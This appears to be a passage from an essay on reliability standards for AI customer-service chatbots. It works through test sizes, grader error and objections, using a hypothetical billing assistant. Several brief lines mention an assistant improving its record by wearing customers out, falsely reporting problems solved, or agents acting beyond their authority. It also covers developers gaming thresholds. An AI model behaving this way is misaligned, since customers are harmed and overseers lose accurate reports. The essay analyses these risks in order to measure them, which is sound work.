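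The clearest definition of reliability comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose 2015 vocabulary is the source of the engineering definition Zhao uses. IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment, adds a measure called the probability of dangerous failure on demand. For a valve that must shut when pressure rises, this is the chance that it stays open. The measure works well for a valve because engineers can specify exactly what it has to do, but a customer's request to a chatbot rarely comes with such a specification.

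The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also publish joint standards on AI. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of characteristics that buyers and developers can use to state requirements. ISO lists a revised edition as a draft open for comment. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3*, the standard provides consistent terms for specifying, measuring and evaluating the quality of AI systems. These terms help a buyer write a contract, but the buyer still has to specify the failure rate and the conditions.

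Other documents deal with measurement. A draft listed by ISO covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 44 published standards and 48 in preparation at the joint committee on AI. Those in preparation include a standard on measuring performance in tasks such as classification, another on evaluating language systems, and guidance on the quality of generative AI's output. The classification methods will be of limited use for assessing chatbots' open-ended answers.

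### A claim about billing disputes

Zhao gives an example of the kind of claim these documents leave developers to write. A customer-support assistant reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, answers billing questions and recommends when to involve a person. It cannot change the account. The company will accept it only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe failures is below 2.5% per billing conversation. The threshold is hypothetical, but the example shows what a company has to settle before testing:

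- **Users.** The claim covers customers with billing disputes, in the mix of problems, languages and circumstances that the company actually sees.
- **Task boundary.** A conversation starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, goes to a person, gives up or reaches a limit on its length. The company has to decide how to score each ending. If customers who give up count as neutral, an assistant could improve its record by wearing them out.
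- **Failure and severity.** Severe failures include materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account details and falsely reporting that the problem is solved. An awkward sentence is a fault but not a severe one.
- **Grader.** Experts review a sample of conversations, and their judgements show how far the company can trust the rules or the model that grade the rest.
- **Version.** The claim applies to one combination of model, instructions, document search, filters and permissions. The grading rules need their own version number, because changing them can alter the measured failure rate while the assistant stays the same.
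- **Expiry.** The record names a review date and the changes that require an earlier test.

### The number of conversations to test

Suppose first that conversations are independent and the grader makes no mistakes. As with Waymo's clean records, the company needs the chance of seeing no severe failures in n conversations at a true rate of 2.5%, which is 0.975^n, to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.975 = 118.3.

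So 119 conversations without a severe failure are enough. The 3/n rule gives nearly the same answer, 120.

If x severe failures occur, the company needs the probability of x or fewer failures, at a true rate of 2.5%, to be no more than 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × 0.025^i × 0.975^(n − i) ≤ 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x.

The smallest n that satisfies this is 188 for one failure, 250 for two and 308 for three. With three failures in 308 conversations, the observed rate is just under 1%, well below the 2.5% that the test is meant to rule out.

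The smallest test is cheap, but it often rejects a good assistant. An assistant with a true severe failure rate of 1% would get through 119 conversations without a severe failure only 30% of the time. It would pass a test of 308 conversations that allows up to three failures 63% of the time. If its true rate were 0.5%, the larger test would raise its chance of passing from 55% to 93%. A developer who is confident in a product therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

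The company has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it starts with 119 conversations, extends the test to 188 if it sees one failure, and extends it again to 250 if it has seen two. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets three chances. Statisticians have designed tests that allow for repeated looks at the data, but these tests need more conversations or stricter limits at each stage.

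In Zhao's illustration, the assistant fails the test because the upper bound on its rate of severe failures is 2.9%, above the 2.5% limit, although the estimated rate is only 1.8%. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give these figures. Failing does not prove that the true rate is above 2.5%. If failures continued at the same rate, the assistant would pass after about 1,400 conversations.

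An accuracy score would not distinguish these two cases, since both would appear as about 98% free of severe failures. But anyone who knows how many questions are behind a score can calculate an upper bound on the error rate. For example, 97.5% accuracy on 1,000 independent questions gives an upper bound of about 3.5%.

### Correlated conversations and missed failures

To allow for conversations with the same customer succeeding or failing together, a rule of thumb from survey research multiplies the required number of conversations by

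1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of conversations per customer and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same customer. With five conversations each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the company needs 167 conversations instead of 119. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3 and the number rises to 357.

The rule is only approximate. In one standard model of correlated outcomes, the beta-binomial, 145 clean conversations would be enough in the first case. The company would also find it hard to estimate r, because a test with no severe failures contains no information about whether such failures cluster. The simplest solution is to test one conversation per customer. The company would then have to give frequent callers extra weight, since they account for more of the conversations it will handle.

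The same problem can also affect many customers. If the company runs its whole test in a week when every policy document is up to date, it learns nothing about what happens when one is wrong, however many customers take part. A multiplier can't correct for this, because the condition of the documents never varied during the test.

If the grader misses a fifth of severe failures, an assistant that fails severely in 2.5% of conversations will appear to fail in only 2%, so the company has to show that the reported rate is below 2%. That takes 149 clean conversations. If the company ignores the missed failures and stops at 119, the real upper bound on the severe failure rate is 3.1%, and the assistant has not met the requirement. The table combines the two corrections.

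| Severe failures found | Independent, perfect grader | Five conversations per customer, r = 0.1 | Grader misses a fifth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 167 | 149 | 209 |
| 1 | 188 | 264 | 236 | 331 |
| 2 | 250 | 350 | 313 | 439 |

The company also has to measure the grader's miss rate. If the grader catches 80 of 100 known severe failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. Using 72% raises the minimum test size from 149 conversations to 165. The estimate of the detection rate also adds its own chance of error to the final result. Experts would probably have to write many of the 100 examples, and invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

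False alarms also matter. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would give a flawless assistant a clean record in only 30% of 119-conversation tests. False alarms are easier to fix than missed failures, because an expert has to review only the few conversations the grader flagged.

### The requirements, and what accuracy already covers

The example implies that a reliability standard would have to require seven things. The last column of the table shows how much of each a developer already provides by publishing an accuracy score from a single run.

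| Requirement | In the billing example | Supplied by an accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Population and mix of uses | Customers with billing disputes, and how often each kind occurs | The test's own mix, which may differ from actual use |
| Repeated runs and rewordings | Conversations in customers' own words, with some repeated | No |
| Severity classes | A separate limit for severe failures | No, every error counts the same |
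| Abstention and confidence rules | When to involve a person, and how many cases the assistant must resolve | No, an abstention usually counts as an error |
| Grader error | The share of severe failures that the grader misses | A grading method, usually without its error rate |
| A bound | 95% upper bound below 2.5% | Yes, if the number of independent questions is known |
| Triggers for retesting | A review date and a list of changes | No, only the version tested |

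An accuracy score is most useful when the developer draws the test questions from actual use and publishes how many there were. For a narrow job with short answers and errors that do similar harm, the score may be nearly enough. A billing assistant needs more than an accuracy score, mainly because a few of its errors do much more harm than the rest and because it can hand cases to a person.

A single limit for all severe failures may be too crude. A company might tolerate wrong advice in 2.5% of conversations but not the disclosure of private details. Showing that disclosures occur in fewer than 0.1% of conversations takes 2,995 conversations without one. For very low limits, a standard could let developers offer evidence other than test conversations, such as proof that the assistant can access only the current customer's account. This restriction makes some disclosures impossible, which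 no feasible number of test conversations could show.

A standard needs a rule for abstention because an assistant that sent every customer to a person would never give wrong advice. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case over. That is reasonable for each case, but a standard also needs a minimum for useful work. If the company wanted 95% confidence that the assistant properly resolves more than 60% of disputes, the assistant would have to properly resolve at least 81 of the 119 conversations.

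Any confidence threshold for handing over a case has to be part of the tested version, because lowering it would send the assistant's less certain answers to customers. A conformal guarantee could help set the threshold, but only while new cases resemble the ones used to set it.

Repeating the same cases gives testers less information about the overall failure rate than running the same number of different conversations. Suppose testers run 119 cases five times each, and the outcomes for the same case have a correlation of 0.5. By the same rule of thumb, those 595 runs contain about as much information as 198 independent conversations. Repeats are useful when customers often ask for the same thing, or when the company wants to know whether a failure will happen every time or only occasionally.

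A random sample of real conversations already contains the customers' own wordings, so, as Zhao warns, a separate penalty for sensitivity to wording would count the same failures twice. Artificial rewordings are more useful when real conversations are scarce, if someone checks that each one keeps the meaning of the original request.

### Other engineering proposals

Zhao's approach centres the assessment on one statistical claim. Pan and colleagues propose a wider programme, based on the requirement that a claim state the definition of failure, the conditions of use and the evidence together. They recommend analysing in advance how a system might fail, testing it under deliberately difficult conditions, recording failures in use and tracking whether repairs reduce them.

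Their programme has an advantage for agents because it divides failures into four levels. A component may give a wrong answer, the agent may skip a check or retry without limit, it may act beyond its authority, or a group of agents may fail together. An overall failure rate does not show which of these happened, so it helps little in deciding what to fix. Zhao leaves a full treatment of agents to later work.

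Pan and colleagues also point out that reports of AI incidents usually omit how much people have used the system, so no one can calculate incident rates from them, as with the Cruise and Zoox crashes. A standard could easily fix this by requiring developers to publish the number of conversations, hours of work or tool calls alongside the number of failures.

Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it through invalid reasoning, which is harder to justify. Invalid reasoning can matter, as the X-ray detectors that relied on markers and shoulder positions show. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, and a customer who receives the correct refund loses nothing if the explanation contains a mistake. A standard would do better to treat bad reasoning as a warning that calls for more tests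 under changed conditions, and to count it as a failure only if the explanation is part of the service.

### Objections to such a standard

**Open-ended use has no fixed profile.** The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot state one mix of uses, but Zhao suggests using a range of plausible mixes when the exact mix is unknown. For example, a company could divide billing disputes into four kinds and require a 95% upper bound below 2.5% for each. The claim would then hold for any mix of the four, but the test would need at least 476 conversations.

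This protection makes the test harder to pass. An assistant with a severe failure rate of 0.5% on every kind of dispute would have only a 9% chance of completing all 476 conversations without a severe failure, so the company would need a larger test that allowed some severe failures. The method also covers only the kinds of request that someone listed. For a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to legal advice, the evidence may support separate claims about several common uses and none about the rest. Zhao accepts that assessors must sometimes report that the evidence does not support a claim.

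Each model update can make earlier test results obsolete, and the cost of retesting depends on the threshold. If an expert takes 15 minutes to review a conversation, the 119 conversations needed for a looser threshold take about 30 hours, which many companies could afford after every important change. The 2,995 needed for a 0.1% threshold take about 750 hours, which few could repeat every month.

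Zhao proposes light monitoring between full tests. If an update raised the rate of severe failures to 5%, a random check of 59 conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a harmless rate of 0.5%, the same check would find one about a quarter of the time, so a single failure should lead to a closer look, not an automatic shutdown. Pan and colleagues would limit retesting to the parts that a documented change affects. That saves work when the company knows what changed, but a supplier may alter a model without telling its customers. A standard would therefore need to require notice of changes as well as tests after them.

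**Developers can game thresholds.** Any fixed limit gives developers a reason to meet it in the easiest way. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an assistant, all with a true severe failure rate of 2.5%, on 119 conversations each. There is about a 64% chance that at least one version will pass, and the developer could publish only that result. The developer could also define severe failures narrowly, choose easy customers for the test or train the assistant on the test conversations.

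A standard could make these tactics harder by requiring developers to register the test before running it and report every attempt. An independent tester could sample new conversations and grade them without knowing which result the developer prefers. Developers could still influence the result to some extent, especially through severity ratings, on which reasonable graders can disagree. Accuracy benchmarks have the same weakness, since developers can tune models to them and report the best of several runs. A written claim at least gives outsiders a definition of failure that they can dispute.

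A pass may encourage a company to deploy a system too early and stop worrying about failures. An assistant that handles 10,000 billing disputes a month with a severe failure rate of 2.5% would still cause 250 such failures a month. Customers would not learn this from the phrase "meets the reliability standard." A legal presumption of conformity could make the problem worse if it were based mainly on paperwork.

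It would help to publish the claim itself, including the expected number of severe failures at the planned scale, instead of a certificate. Zhao distinguishes reliability from safety and security, so passing a reliability standard would not show that an assistant can withstand attackers or avoid rare disasters. A company could start with a few hundred supervised conversations and expand its use of the assistant only as the upper bound on the failure rate falls.

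That would not remove the pressure to release a product once it has passed. But companies already release chatbots based on benchmark scores, often without publishing any estimate of how often they fail in use. A standard would do harm if it made decisions less careful, which is most likely in fields such as medicine that already require trials. In customer service, where many companies have no such requirement, a modest test with a published limit would probably be an improvement.
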